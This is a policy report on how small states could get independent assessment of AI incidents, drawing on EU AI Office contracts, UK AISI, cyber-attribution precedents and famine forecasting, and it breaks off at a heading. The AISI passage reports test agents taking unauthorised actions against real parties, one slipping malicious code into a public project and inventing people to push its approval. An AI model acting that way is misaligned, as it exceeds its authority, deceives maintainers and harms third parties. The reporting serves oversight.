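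| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group (lead), TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Not known |

FAR.AI and Technopolis both expect to work for about three years. If the loss-of-control contract also lasts that long, it is worth about €600,000 a year, shared between at least two organisations. In six days at OpenAI, METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of its models. The Office has therefore bought advice and tests, and would need much more money for an investigation of that size.

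The contract is unlikely to make METR dependent on the EU, since METR describes it as a small part of its income. But some of the contractors have other government clients. SecureBio (2026), which develops tests for biological threats, had already won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Sharing contractors makes it cheaper for a new client to hire an experienced team, but SecureBio would be working for both sides if the US and the EU disagreed about an American model.

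### The powers behind the contracts

The EU's AI Act gives the Office the legal power to monitor whether developers comply (Article 89) and to evaluate their models (Article 92). Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to conduct an evaluation when the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk to the Union. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A warning from the Act's scientific panel can prompt an evaluation of systemic risk. This panel is separate from the UN's. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members in June. A developer that refuses access can be fined.

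The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), and the machines that host it. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's employees can access, and it can have the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so there has been little time to see how developers respond.

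These terms are far better than those METR got from OpenAI that summer, but METR's contract with the Office doesn't automatically give it these terms. The Commission must first appoint an organisation as an independent expert for an evaluation. It can choose from people who answered an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procedure under the EU's financial rules. The appointed expert could then examine a model that the developer would never have shown them voluntarily.

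Before the regulation, non-profit evaluators may have found it easier than regulators to get access to models. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had already tested four developers' internal models by the spring of 2026, under agreements that the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped it to negotiate. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in METR's public report, but they had no editorial control, according to METR. In May the Commission was still discussing access with two of these companies. OpenAI had offered to let it use a new cybersecurity model, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not got past four or five meetings, Sharecast News (2026) reported. Anthropic probably gave METR access before the Commission because it had less to fear from a non-profit with no legal powers.

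### Conflicts of interest

When the Commission appoints an expert under Article 92, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also check for contracts between the expert and any developer over at least the previous 12 months, including developers whose models are not under evaluation. The expert must declare its interests, keep what it learns confidential and maintain proper security. The developer can object to the choice of expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence.

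METR would have a lot to declare because it has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It takes no money from them, but the rule covers contracts of any kind, and METR's free use of models might count as shared resources. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude organisations with such ties. This is probably wise, because an organisation with no such contracts in the past year would be easier to defend as independent but might never have examined one of these models with internal access.

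The confidentiality rule affects governments outside the EU. Suppose the Commission hires a contractor to evaluate a model after an incident in Europe, and the same model has caused trouble in Ghana. The contractor may know what went wrong but be unable to tell the Ghanaian government. The tests it builds for the Commission are also private. This makes sense because developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen, but other states then can't reuse much of what the EU has paid for.

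The Office's powers are also limited because the Act exempts internal tests of unreleased models, and several of the year's worst incidents happened during such tests. A European breach like the one at the Medicare portal might therefore not give the Office grounds for an evaluation.

### Whether a small state could do the same

Many governments could afford to pay a contractor €600,000 a year, and most governments without experts would gain something from it. The contractor could test the models that local hospitals and ministries already use, critically review a developer's account of an incident, and write the questions officials should ask the company.

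The Article 92 powers are much harder to copy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models. As of 30 July, none of the other 19 legally required model developers to undergo evaluation. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings. The paper is a working draft and predates Australia's plan to require independent evaluation, but Australia is richer than most of the states that need help.

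A state could pass such a law at any time, but, as with a duty to report incidents, a developer could leave a small market instead of obeying, which would mostly hurt the country's own users. The Commission's threats are stronger because it can keep a model from hundreds of millions of customers. A developer would also find it harder to leave a group of neighbouring states with a common rule. A government that buys AI services for its ministries has some leverage as a customer and could require prompt notice of incidents in its contracts, although this wouldn't help with an agent from a company it buys nothing from.

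Small states without AI rules of their own may still benefit from European ones. Schwab and colleagues describe two views of how much. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation, because separate paperwork is cheap. On the other, safety measures required by the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a less safe version for other markets would cost too much. Both views could be right. A Kenyan user might get a safer model because of the EU's rules, while the Kenyan government got none of the evidence about the model that it would need after an incident.

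### What Britain's institute makes public

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own technical staff to test the most capable models, but a contract notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, shows that it also buys evaluation work. It publishes reports on AI trends and guidance on isolating test systems, and in the summer of 2026 it published an account of an incident it had caused.

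AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. To test the models at their most capable, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that several cases came close to causing it.

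The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the 28th. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI concedes that it relied on general security monitoring and that a system built to watch the tests as they ran could have caught the agents sooner.

AISI also published its total number of runs, so readers can calculate a base rate, which they can't do from OpenAI's disclosures in the Medicare case. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model, or about one in five. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to complete within the rules. The one-in-five rate is therefore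 not a reliable estimate of the chance that a Mythos agent in a minister's department would attack someone. She could still reasonably conclude that the behaviour is more than a one-off, and ask what her own agents can reach on the internet.

Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and helped it notify the users whom the agent had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and continued to work with Anthropic and OpenAI. The public account doesn't mention briefing any foreign government. Britain may well have told its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but such exchanges are normally secret. A government outside the alliance has to rely on the published account, which is unusually detailed in this case, and can't tell how much it is missing.

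Some of the practical help is also limited to one country. AISI recommends a free early-warning service that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs for UK organisations. A ministry in Malawi could follow AISI's general advice to treat code from strangers with care, but would need another source of alerts about its own network.

AISI intends to have METR review the incident independently, and the two were still working out the scope when AISI published. It is a good sign that a government body wants outsiders to check its work. But METR lists AISI among its funders, and both need the goodwill of Anthropic and OpenAI. A reviewer without these ties would be more convincing, if one with enough experience could be found.

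### The network of institutes

Governments formally share some of this work through an international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members compare ways of testing models, but the network has no inspectors to send to a country after an incident.

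Its joint exercises have mostly taught members about testing itself. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and learned that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and the institutes found that they still needed people to check AI graders' verdicts. In 2025 members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, again mainly to learn how to run such tests.

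The language results are useful to Kenya. They give a ministry planning a Kiswahili chatbot a reason to test it in that language, regardless of the developer's results in English. Kenya also has regulatory ambitions, since Schwab and colleagues count its draft rules for AI providers, along with Nigeria's, among the most demanding in their sample. As the only African founder, Kenya can argue for the languages and harms that matter to its neighbours, but it can't represent the whole continent because other African countries didn't appoint it to do so.

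Non-members can read the published results and copy the methods. Tanzania, where tens of millions speak Kiswahili, can use the findings just as Kenya can, but it has no say in what the network tests next and may not hear what members tell each other privately. Even members can't rely on being warned, as Australia discovered in the Medicare case. The joint exercises are planned well in advance and use models the institutes can already obtain, so they would not have revealed what an unreleased model was doing inside OpenAI.

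### Public or private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine American auditing regimes, including those for aviation, medical software and financial reporting, to work out who should audit advanced AI. It divides an audit into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only supervises the auditors.

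Four conditions seemed to explain much of the difference. Public bodies did more where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive, or checking a company's claims was expensive. Advanced AI meets all four, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could do more of the work on company governance, security and tests that need only a model's answers. In a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States, an effective public body might need hundreds of staff, paid for by taxes and industry fees.

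The study is a limited guide to incidents. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions, but they did not measure whether the nine regimes worked. They also studied oversight within a single country, whose government can order a company to cooperate and is accountable to the people at risk.

The case for a public assessor is still strong for a government that has its own institute. The law can give a public assessor a right to evidence, and the assessor can hire staff with security clearance, who are allowed to read intelligence about whether a hostile state was behind an attack. It can also plan on a budget that does not depend on a foundation's next grant. The EU's contractors know roughly what they will be doing until 2028, and many non-profits cannot plan that far ahead.

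Most of these advantages shrink when another country borrows the assessor. The British institute's staff may have clearance to read secret material, but they can't pass it to a government outside the circle of allies. Like the proposed monitor, the borrower would also be relying on an institute that has only voluntary access and is loyal to one government. For the American institute, that loyalty is an official duty. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave it the job of defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Its engineers may be as honest as before, but a foreign ministry that asked them whether an American developer was to blame for an incident would be relying on a body that is also supposed to protect that developer from foreign rules.

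A small state that relies on another country's institute has no say if a change of government there alters the institute's purpose. A non-profit's board can change its priorities too, but a dissatisfied client can hire someone else. A small state should probably use what public institutes publish, which is free and often very good, and pay an outside assessor to explain what it means for the country's own systems. Before an incident happens, it should also try to get a written promise of notice from an institute.

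## Attributing cyberattacks without governments

A government that relies on another state's institute also depends on that state's politics. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) tried to avoid the same problem for cyberattacks. It was published by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank with historic ties to the US military, and proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium, a permanent group of experts that would investigate major attacks and publish who was responsible. No state could be a member. The proposal is the closest precedent for a non-state assessor of AI incidents, but nobody appears to have set up the consortium.

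### What victims had to rely on

Davis and colleagues reviewed 19 attacks from 1986 to 2017. They found no common method for weighing evidence and no common scale for saying how sure an investigator was.

In February 2016, attackers used the SWIFT banking network to send false instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh's central bank had an account. They tried to take $951 million and got $101 million before the New York bank stopped them. About $20 million came back from Sri Lanka, but most of the other $81 million was still missing in 2017. Different parts of the Bangladeshi government accused different states and criminals. By mid-2016, private investigators had found traces of at least three intruders and linked one of them to the Lazarus group, which researchers associate with North Korea. American officials suggested in March 2017 that North Korea was involved,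 but gave no evidence. More than a year after the theft, Bangladesh still had only its own officials' guesses, reports from companies that sell security services, and a foreign government's suggestion.

Early guesses can also be badly wrong. In April 2015, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and covered its social media accounts with propaganda for the Islamic State. Most people blamed the Islamic State, because the technical clues and the motive seemed to fit. Two months later the security company FireEye traced the attack to a Russian group called APT28. The propaganda was a false flag, evidence planted to shift the blame to someone else.

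### How the consortium would have worked

The RAND researchers had three reasons for keeping states out of the consortium. Governments often base their accusations on secret intelligence, so nobody else can check them. They accuse each other for political purposes and would try to influence the findings. They would also steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Excluding states would also let the consortium start work sooner, without waiting for the major powers to agree on a treaty.

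Without states, the consortium would have had no intelligence agencies to draw on. John Davis, who led the study, conceded in CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* that some attacks can't be traced without intercepted messages or human sources. He thought the gain in perceived independence would more than make up for the lack of intelligence agencies. If the consortium couldn't trace an attack without government intelligence, it could announce this, and states could volunteer information for it to use or ignore.

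Davis and colleagues cite several cases as proof that private experts can often attribute cyberattacks without governments' help, but one of them, the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, only partly supports this. In February 2016, a coalition of security companies published detailed evidence tying the hack to the Lazarus group. The coalition did not accuse the North Korean state, so it left open the question that mattered most to diplomats. The American government had accused North Korea 14 months earlier, without publishing its evidence.

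The consortium would have had 20 to 40 members from security and technology companies, universities and research organisations, including lawyers and experts on international policy. The suggested members included CrowdStrike from the United States, Kaspersky from Russia and Huawei from China. This variety was meant to limit the influence of any one member's loyalties. Critics had accused Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks, and the CIA's investment fund had partly financed FireEye.

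Only a victim could bring a case, and the consortium could refuse it. A minority of members might be enough to accept one, just as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case. The victim would open its network to the investigators under confidentiality agreements. A small team, often fewer than ten people, would do most of the forensic work, while the other members supervised and looked for flaws in the conclusions. Members would analyse the evidence separately, so that companies didn't have to reveal their methods to competitors, and then try to reach a consensus. If they couldn't, the consortium would record majority and minority opinions.

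The rules on evidence were meant to prevent another misattribution like the one in the TV5Monde case. The consortium would give less weight to clues that are easy to fake, state its confidence in each finding, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. The parties concerned would see the main findings before publication and have a fixed period to respond. The consortium would then publish its findings in every case, with technical details for other experts to examine and network administrators to use, but would not recommend any punishment.

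Davis and colleagues gave much less thought to funding. They suggested that foundations could pay at first, on condition that the consortium later sought funding from a body such as the United Nations. But governments would then be funding a consortium designed to exclude them as members. They also suggested that technology and telecommunications companies could pool the money, since attackers use their networks and software. These companies can afford it, but they would be paying for investigations that might find their own products at fault.

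Microsoft paid for the study, and the researchers named it as a possible funder and member of the organisation they proposed. Microsoft had already called for an international attribution body, so it was funding research into an idea it supported. Its version was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and included governments. The researchers rejected the inclusion of governments, an important part of Microsoft's proposal, which suggests that they were free to disagree with their sponsor, at least on the design.

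### Why nobody built it

Microsoft promoted the consortium when the study came out. Moutot (2017), in *Experts, Microsoft push for global NGO to expose hackers*, reported for AFP that Microsoft executive Paul Nicholas said the world had no trusted international organisation for this work. University researchers also took up the idea, including the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech. According to ICT4Peace's *Meeting report workshop on trusted attribution in cyberspace*, researchers from Georgia Tech, Toronto and Zurich described a working group of university-based organisations.

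About two dozen people attended that workshop, held in Zurich in August 2019 by ICT4Peace, a Swiss advocacy organisation. They included officials from a few European government agencies, one Chinese participant and one Russian. Internet Governance Project's *Just the facts building an independent attribution institution* (2019) reports that one government wanted its own attribution organisation as a "tool for diplomatic pressure", while another thought that governments would reject any outcome unless they had first agreed on a treaty. The Georgia Tech researchers had also heard elsewhere that some governments didn't want to give up the power to attribute attacks, because they considered it political.

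The academics and companies at the workshop discussed a more modest plan. A network of universities and security firms would choose an incident, spend up to 12 months establishing the facts, and review each other's work. The network would not accuse anyone publicly, though individual members could. This would have spared governments some discomfort, but the Internet Governance Project doubted that it would achieve enough. Anyone could pick out the facts that suited them, and the network would have no agreed statement to correct them with. The schedule would also have been far too slow for a government in a crisis.

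The last public activity on the idea seems to be a two-day online workshop in May 2020, described in Internet Governance Project's *Workshop synopsis building transnational attribution day 1* (2020). No one involved appears to have published a full explanation of why the consortium never formed. The attitude of governments was probably one cause. The consortium didn't need their permission, but its findings would have had little effect if every government had ignored them. A treaty might have won their support, but Milton Mueller of the Georgia Tech group considered one hardly feasible, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber-accountability*.

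Companies also had reasons to hesitate before joining the consortium. Davis and colleagues had noticed that security firms publish attributions quickly and prominently to attract clients. A firm that joined would have had to share credit with competitors and wait for their agreement. And in 2019 Microsoft put money into a different organisation, the CyberPeace Institute.

The dispute over whether attribution is political was never settled either. The Georgia Tech researchers argued that who carried out an attack is a factual question, even if the decision to announce the answer is political. They are right in principle, but investigators often have to fill gaps in the technical evidence by asking who stood to gain. RAND's method included such "political indicators". An accused state can challenge that part of the reasoning, whoever the investigators are.

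### A spyware investigation in Catalonia

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has attributed attacks for years without a consortium. In 2020 the press reported that someone had used Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group, against a leading Catalan politician. The lab then worked with civil society organisations to find out how many other Catalans had been targeted.

Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* (April 2022) identified at least 65 people whom attackers had targeted or infected with spyware. Attackers used Pegasus against 63 of them and Candiru, a competing product, against four, including two people targeted with both. The victims included Catalan presidents, members of the European Parliament, lawyers and some of their relatives. The researchers collected forensic evidence from people who had agreed to take part in the study, and named victims only with their consent.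 They also discovered a previously undisclosed weakness that let attackers infect some iPhones without the owner tapping on anything. There may have been more victims, because the lab's tools work best on iPhones and most people in Spain used Android phones.

The lab said that strong circumstantial evidence pointed to a link with the Spanish authorities, but it did not conclusively attribute the operation to anyone. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher there, said the evidence suggested "one or more entities in the Spanish government", according to VilaWeb's *Citizen Lab sees solid evidence linking Spain to the Catalangate* (2022). The victims could hardly have asked their own government for an impartial investigation, because it was the main suspect.

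Before publication, the lab gave a selection of the Pegasus cases to Amnesty International's technical laboratory, which confirmed that the forensic method worked. In *The Pegasus spyware scandal* (2023), José Javier Olivas Osuna, a political scientist at a Spanish university, did not accept this as independent validation. He also complained that the lab was not transparent enough, was too confident that its method produced no false positives, and had entrusted the fieldwork to a political activist. He left open whether Spain had spied on the people in the study. But he argued that the report was not good enough for a court or a parliamentary inquiry, and that experts with no connection to the lab or Amnesty should repeat the analyses.

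On 15 December 2022, eight months after publishing its *CatalanGate Report* (2022), Citizen Lab found that a labelling error had led it to list the Catalan politician Toni Comín as infected when the infected phone belonged to someone else. In its correction, the lab said it had found no infection on the devices of his that it checked, but had never been able to examine the main phone he used at the time because he couldn't remember the password. The lab reviewed all the forensically confirmed cases by hand and found no other such errors.

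This partly supports Olivas Osuna. Amnesty had tested the method on a sample, but someone can still put the wrong name on a result when the method is sound. An outside analyst who repeated every analysis from the original phones might have caught the mistake before publication. But the error was clerical and gives no reason to think the tools detect spyware where there is none. The lab also corrected it openly, which very few governments have done with their own attributions.

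Spain dismissed its spy chief about three weeks after the report came out, according to a BBC article cited in the notes to Chasing Shadows' *Chapter 16*. The report may have contributed to the dismissal, but Spain did not admit responsibility by dismissing her, and the lab's evidence against the Spanish state remained circumstantial. In 2024 the human rights group Irídia named three businesspeople at NSO Group as responsible for the espionage, and cited a police report, according to Catalan News' *International investigation names responsible behind Catalangate espionage using Pegasus*. This is still an accusation by campaigners, but the police report suggests that the Toronto researchers' work gave the authorities something to investigate.

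### An institute that chose to help victims

The CyberPeace Institute in Geneva began with an aim close to RAND's. After two very damaging attacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, security executives at Microsoft imagined an independent non-profit that would combine their data with other companies' to identify attackers. Microsoft designed and funded it together with Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, and it opened in 2019. By then its tasks had broadened. According to its launch announcement, it would help vulnerable communities, promote transparency about attacks, and advance discussion of acceptable behaviour online.

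Helping victims has become the largest visible part of the institute's work. Now called Protect.ngo, it gives free security support to nearly 700 non-profit organisations, according to TechTarget's *How agentic AI threat intelligence aids NGO cyber defense*. Volunteers from the security industry provide much of this support. The municipality of The Hague has extended the programme to all non-profits in the city and puts the number of volunteers and partners worldwide at more than 1,400.

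By March 2025, the institute's analysts had also documented about 1,100 attacks on non-profits by manually searching the news, social media and criminal forums. They then started using a commercial AI system to collect and compare reports, though a person still checks its output. They still often can't tell who was responsible. Miles Collins, one of the analysts, told TechTarget that many of the non-profits have such a small online presence that it is hard to gather enough evidence for technical attribution. Ministries in small states might have the same problem if they keep few logs.

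Microsoft remains close to the institute. In March 2026 they were jointly holding private discussions for diplomats in Geneva, according to Geneva Graduate Institute's *CyberPeace Conversations* (2026). This is not improper, and a charity that repairs computers can accept a software company's help without much harm. The relationship would be more awkward if the institute had to judge whether a flaw in Microsoft's software had let an attacker into a foreign ministry.

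The institute has lasted seven years, while the consortium never opened. One likely reason is that the institute's main service threatens nobody powerful. Clinics welcome free help with their passwords, and no government has to respond. For governments looking for outside help, this suggests that practical assistance is easier to sustain than public accusation. But the institute serves non-profits, so a ministry would need a similar service of its own.

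### What makes an attribution convincing

Davis and colleagues thought an investigator's credibility depended on strong evidence, skill, a record of being right, a reputation for impartiality, and a transparent method that others review. A new organisation has no track record, so people would judge its first few findings almost entirely by the evidence it published.

In 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing data from at least 141 organisations. It published more than 3,000 technical clues, including internet addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious programs. Other organisations could search their own networks for these clues, and sceptics could challenge specific evidence. The head of a smaller security firm, for example, objected that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits. Mandiant admitted that publication had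 a drawback, because attackers change their tools once they know which ones have been discovered. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony, by contrast, it withheld much of its evidence to protect its sources, so outside experts could neither confirm nor refute the finding.

An investigator also has to state how confident it is, and one overall level is rarely enough. Identifying the people behind an attack is harder than finding the computers they used, and showing that a government gave the order is harder still. The Catalan report handled this well by stating that the lab was very confident that particular phones had been infected, but much less confident about who was responsible. A foreign minister who reads only "strong evidence of an attack by Spain" would miss this distinction, so an assessor should write the summary herself and include it.

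Accused states almost never accept the finding. China rejected Mandiant's report and pointed out that internet addresses can be stolen. An accused state can also refuse to share what it knows. International courts have declined to shift the burden of proof to a state merely because it alone holds the relevant information, according to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *International accountability mechanism political and legal feasability summary*, which cites cases from 1949 and 2004. The accuser therefore has to prove its case without that state's information.

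RAND's design had some remedies for this. The consortium might include experts from the accused country, and the accused could respond before publication. A government would find it harder to dismiss a finding as enemy propaganda if its own country's experts had agreed with it. Chinese and European experts have found some common ground. A working group of both has recommended clearer thresholds for attribution and better evidence, and wants states to avoid public accusations without enough support, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*. But such experts may come under pressure at home. The most realistic aim is often to convince other countries, which can then decide whether to impose sanctions or help the victim.

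AI agents make attribution harder because a government must also find out whether anyone ordered the attack. In November 2026 the fundraising company DonorPerfect took its software offline for 11,000 customers after an attack in which, according to its president, the attackers used AI bots (Lake, 2026, *Nonprofit fundraising platforms like GoFundMe Pro, DonorPerfect are under attack*). A victim may recognise automation from the speed and volume of an attack, but it can seldom tell from its own records who, if anyone, directed the agents, as the Medicare breach showed. After Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion in July, OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents. If the target had been the power grid of a country in a tense dispute with its neighbour, that country could have retaliated against the wrong party in that time. Vindobona's *OSCE Conference in Zug Discusses De-escalation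 in Cyberspace* (2026) reports that officials from 57 states discussed how to stop cyber incidents from escalating in this way at a conference in Switzerland in 2026. A hostile state could also disguise a deliberate attack as a runaway agent. An outside assessor might not know the answer within days either, but it could quickly publish what the evidence did and did not establish, and ask the main developers to search their records. That would give a minister under pressure to strike back a public reason to wait.

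## Early warning of famine and epidemics

Outside organisations have been warning governments about hunger and disease for decades, whereas RAND's consortium never investigated an attack. Researchers have checked many of the famine forecasts against later conditions, so there is good evidence of their accuracy. There is also evidence of what happens to a warning service when a funder stops paying or a government stops cooperating.

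### How forecasters anticipate a famine

The American aid agency USAID founded the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985, after famines in East and West Africa. The US government wanted to prevent suffering, but also mass migration and instability (Emanuel, *U.S. famine warning system comes back, but questions loom*, 2025). By early 2025 the network covered more than 30 countries, and a private contractor, Chemonics International, ran it for USAID (Kent, *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*, 2025). Its primary objective was to give USAID's humanitarian bureau the information it needed (Agrilinks, *Climate Services for Famine Early Warning*). FEWS NET is therefore an outside assessor for Somalia or Yemen, but it is a government program.

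FEWS NET's analysts divide a country into zones where people get their food and income in similar ways. For each zone, they start from present conditions and make assumptions about the next eight months, including rain, harvests, prices and fighting. Scientists at American government agencies and the University of California check the weather assumptions, according to *How climate forecasts strengthen food security*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO. The analysts then work out what would most likely happen to households. For example, herders in one district might sell goats to buy maize. If the rains fail, the goats get thin and sell for less while maize gets more expensive, and the analysts estimate when families will no longer be able to buy enough. They publish one projection for roughly the first four months and another for the next four.

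Each projection uses a scale of 1 (minimal), 2 (stressed), 3 (crisis), 4 (emergency) and 5 (famine). The scale comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and regional bodies that began in 2004. The IPC mainly classifies how bad hunger is now, though it also makes projections. In each country, a working group that usually includes the government compares household surveys, measurements of children, prices and other evidence, and tries to agree on a class for every area.

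An area is in famine when it meets three conditions, which FEWS NET (2024) summarises:

- at least 20 per cent of the population faces an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

In a district of 100,000 people, the last condition means 20 deaths a day. A finding of famine therefore describes a disaster already under way, and governments that wait for one before acting have missed the early warning. Many households can also be starving in an area that does not meet the conditions for famine. The IPC fact sheet (2025) puts such households in a separate category, "catastrophe".

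Neither FEWS NET nor a country's working group can declare a famine without the Famine Review Committee, a panel of four to six independent experts on food security and nutrition who check how much evidence there is and how reliable it is. Devex's *How is a famine declared?* explains that the country's working group or another IPC partner can ask for a review. The committee dates from 2014 and had met about 20 times by 2024, according to *Five levels of famine prevention* (Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell, 2024).

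The committee can settle disputes between the people who know a country best. In November 2020, South Sudan's working group couldn't agree on how many people in six counties were in the worst class. It asked the IPC's central office for a quality review on 17 November, and two days later the reviewers called in the committee because some indicators in Pibor county had passed the famine thresholds (IPC (2020)). The committee can also overrule FEWS NET, the best-known forecaster. It reviewed FEWS NET's analysis of northern Gaza in May 2024 and did not accept it (World Peace Foundation, *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024)). Two months later the committee found famine in part of Darfur, in western Sudan, on "reasonable evidence", a category for places where fighting or obstruction has left the data incomplete.

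### How often the forecasts were right

The usual test compares the forecast for an area with the class that the same organisation later gives that area. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) applied this test to FEWS NET's work in Ethiopia from January 2011 to June 2017. Accuracy was high overall, but lower in the north-east, where hunger is most common, and mixed where an area was passing from adequate food into crisis. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva, 2020) extended the test to the Greater Horn of Africa, where most of the errors came from weather disasters and conflicts that the forecasters had not foreseen.

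David Backer and Trey Billing covered far more countries in 2021 by dividing the map into a grid. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) used FEWS NET's own zones instead. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compared FEWS NET with the IPC in Somalia.

| Study | Forecasts tested | Share that matched the later class |
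|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | FEWS NET, 25 African countries, 2009–2020 | 84 per cent |
| Bertetti and colleagues | FEWS NET, the first few months ahead, 24 African countries and Yemen, from 2016 | 78 per cent |
| Seyffer and colleagues | FEWS NET, about 4 to 8 months ahead, Somalia, 2017–2025 | 61.8 per cent |
| Seyffer and colleagues | IPC, about 1 to 6 months ahead, Somalia, 2017–2025 | 64.5 per cent |

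An accuracy of 78 per cent is only slightly better than predicting no change. Bertetti and colleagues also tested a rule that simply repeated each area's last class, and it was right about 76 per cent of the time. The rule scores well because hunger changes slowly in most places. FEWS NET was right about 92 per cent of the time in Uganda, which usually has enough food, but only 60 per cent in South Sudan and 57 per cent in Somalia, where governments and charities most need a forecast. A government comparing assessors should therefore ask how they did when conditions changed.

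Forecasts were less accurate for severe hunger. In Somalia, fewer than half of the forecasts of class 3 or 4 matched the later class, and a forecast of class 4 was more often followed by a lower class than by class 4. There were too few famine forecasts to judge their accuracy. For FEWS NET as a whole, Howe and colleagues cite Backer and Billing's study as finding that only 29 per cent of famine forecasts were accurate. They describe the study's 84 per cent figure as the accuracy for crises of class 3 or above, but Bertetti and colleagues describe it as the overall accuracy, so the exact figure for crises is uncertain. Both groups report that accuracy fell sharply in the worst cases.

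A sound famine forecast may turn out wrong because donors sent food in time to prevent the famine. Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied the IPC, says in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*: "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong." This explanation is convenient for forecasters, but it is sometimes true. One way to check it would be to compare forecasts for places that received aid with forecasts for places that didn't. If the predicted famines also failed to occur where no aid arrived, the forecasters were probably too pessimistic.

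The later assessments used to check forecasts can also be wrong. Most of these studies compare FEWS NET's forecasts with its own later judgements. Seyffer and colleagues found that FEWS NET and the IPC gave Somalia almost the same average class for current conditions, 2.26 and 2.28. This is some reassurance, but both organisations could have made the same mistake. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025), by Michelson, Erin Lentz and others, examined nearly 10,000 IPC assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. An area enters class 3 when 20 per cent of its people are in crisis, and the study found suspiciously many areas just below that threshold. It estimated that 293.1 million people were in crisis or worse, while the IPC had counted 226.9 million.

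Many users of the IPC's figures had assumed that it exaggerated. The researchers think analysts undercount when the evidence conflicts because they fear being accused of exaggerating. If analysts in Somalia did the same, some forecasts that seemed too pessimistic may have been right, and the later assessments too low. An AI assessor could face similar pressure, since developers and sceptics would be quick to publicise a false alarm.

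An accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a response. Seyffer and colleagues recount that an early review found FEWS NET's warnings before the 2011 famine in Somalia timely and accurate, but decision-makers did not act on them. The famine killed an estimated 258,000 people. In Ethiopia five years later, according to Emanuel, aid organisations used FEWS NET's warnings of a severe drought to put food in the right places in time, and nobody starved to death. Choularton and Krishnamurthy found that the network's accuracy in Ethiopia dropped during the 2015–16 El Niño, the climate pattern behind that drought. Donors could still act on a warning that was broadly correct but wrong about some districts.

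### Pressure from a funder

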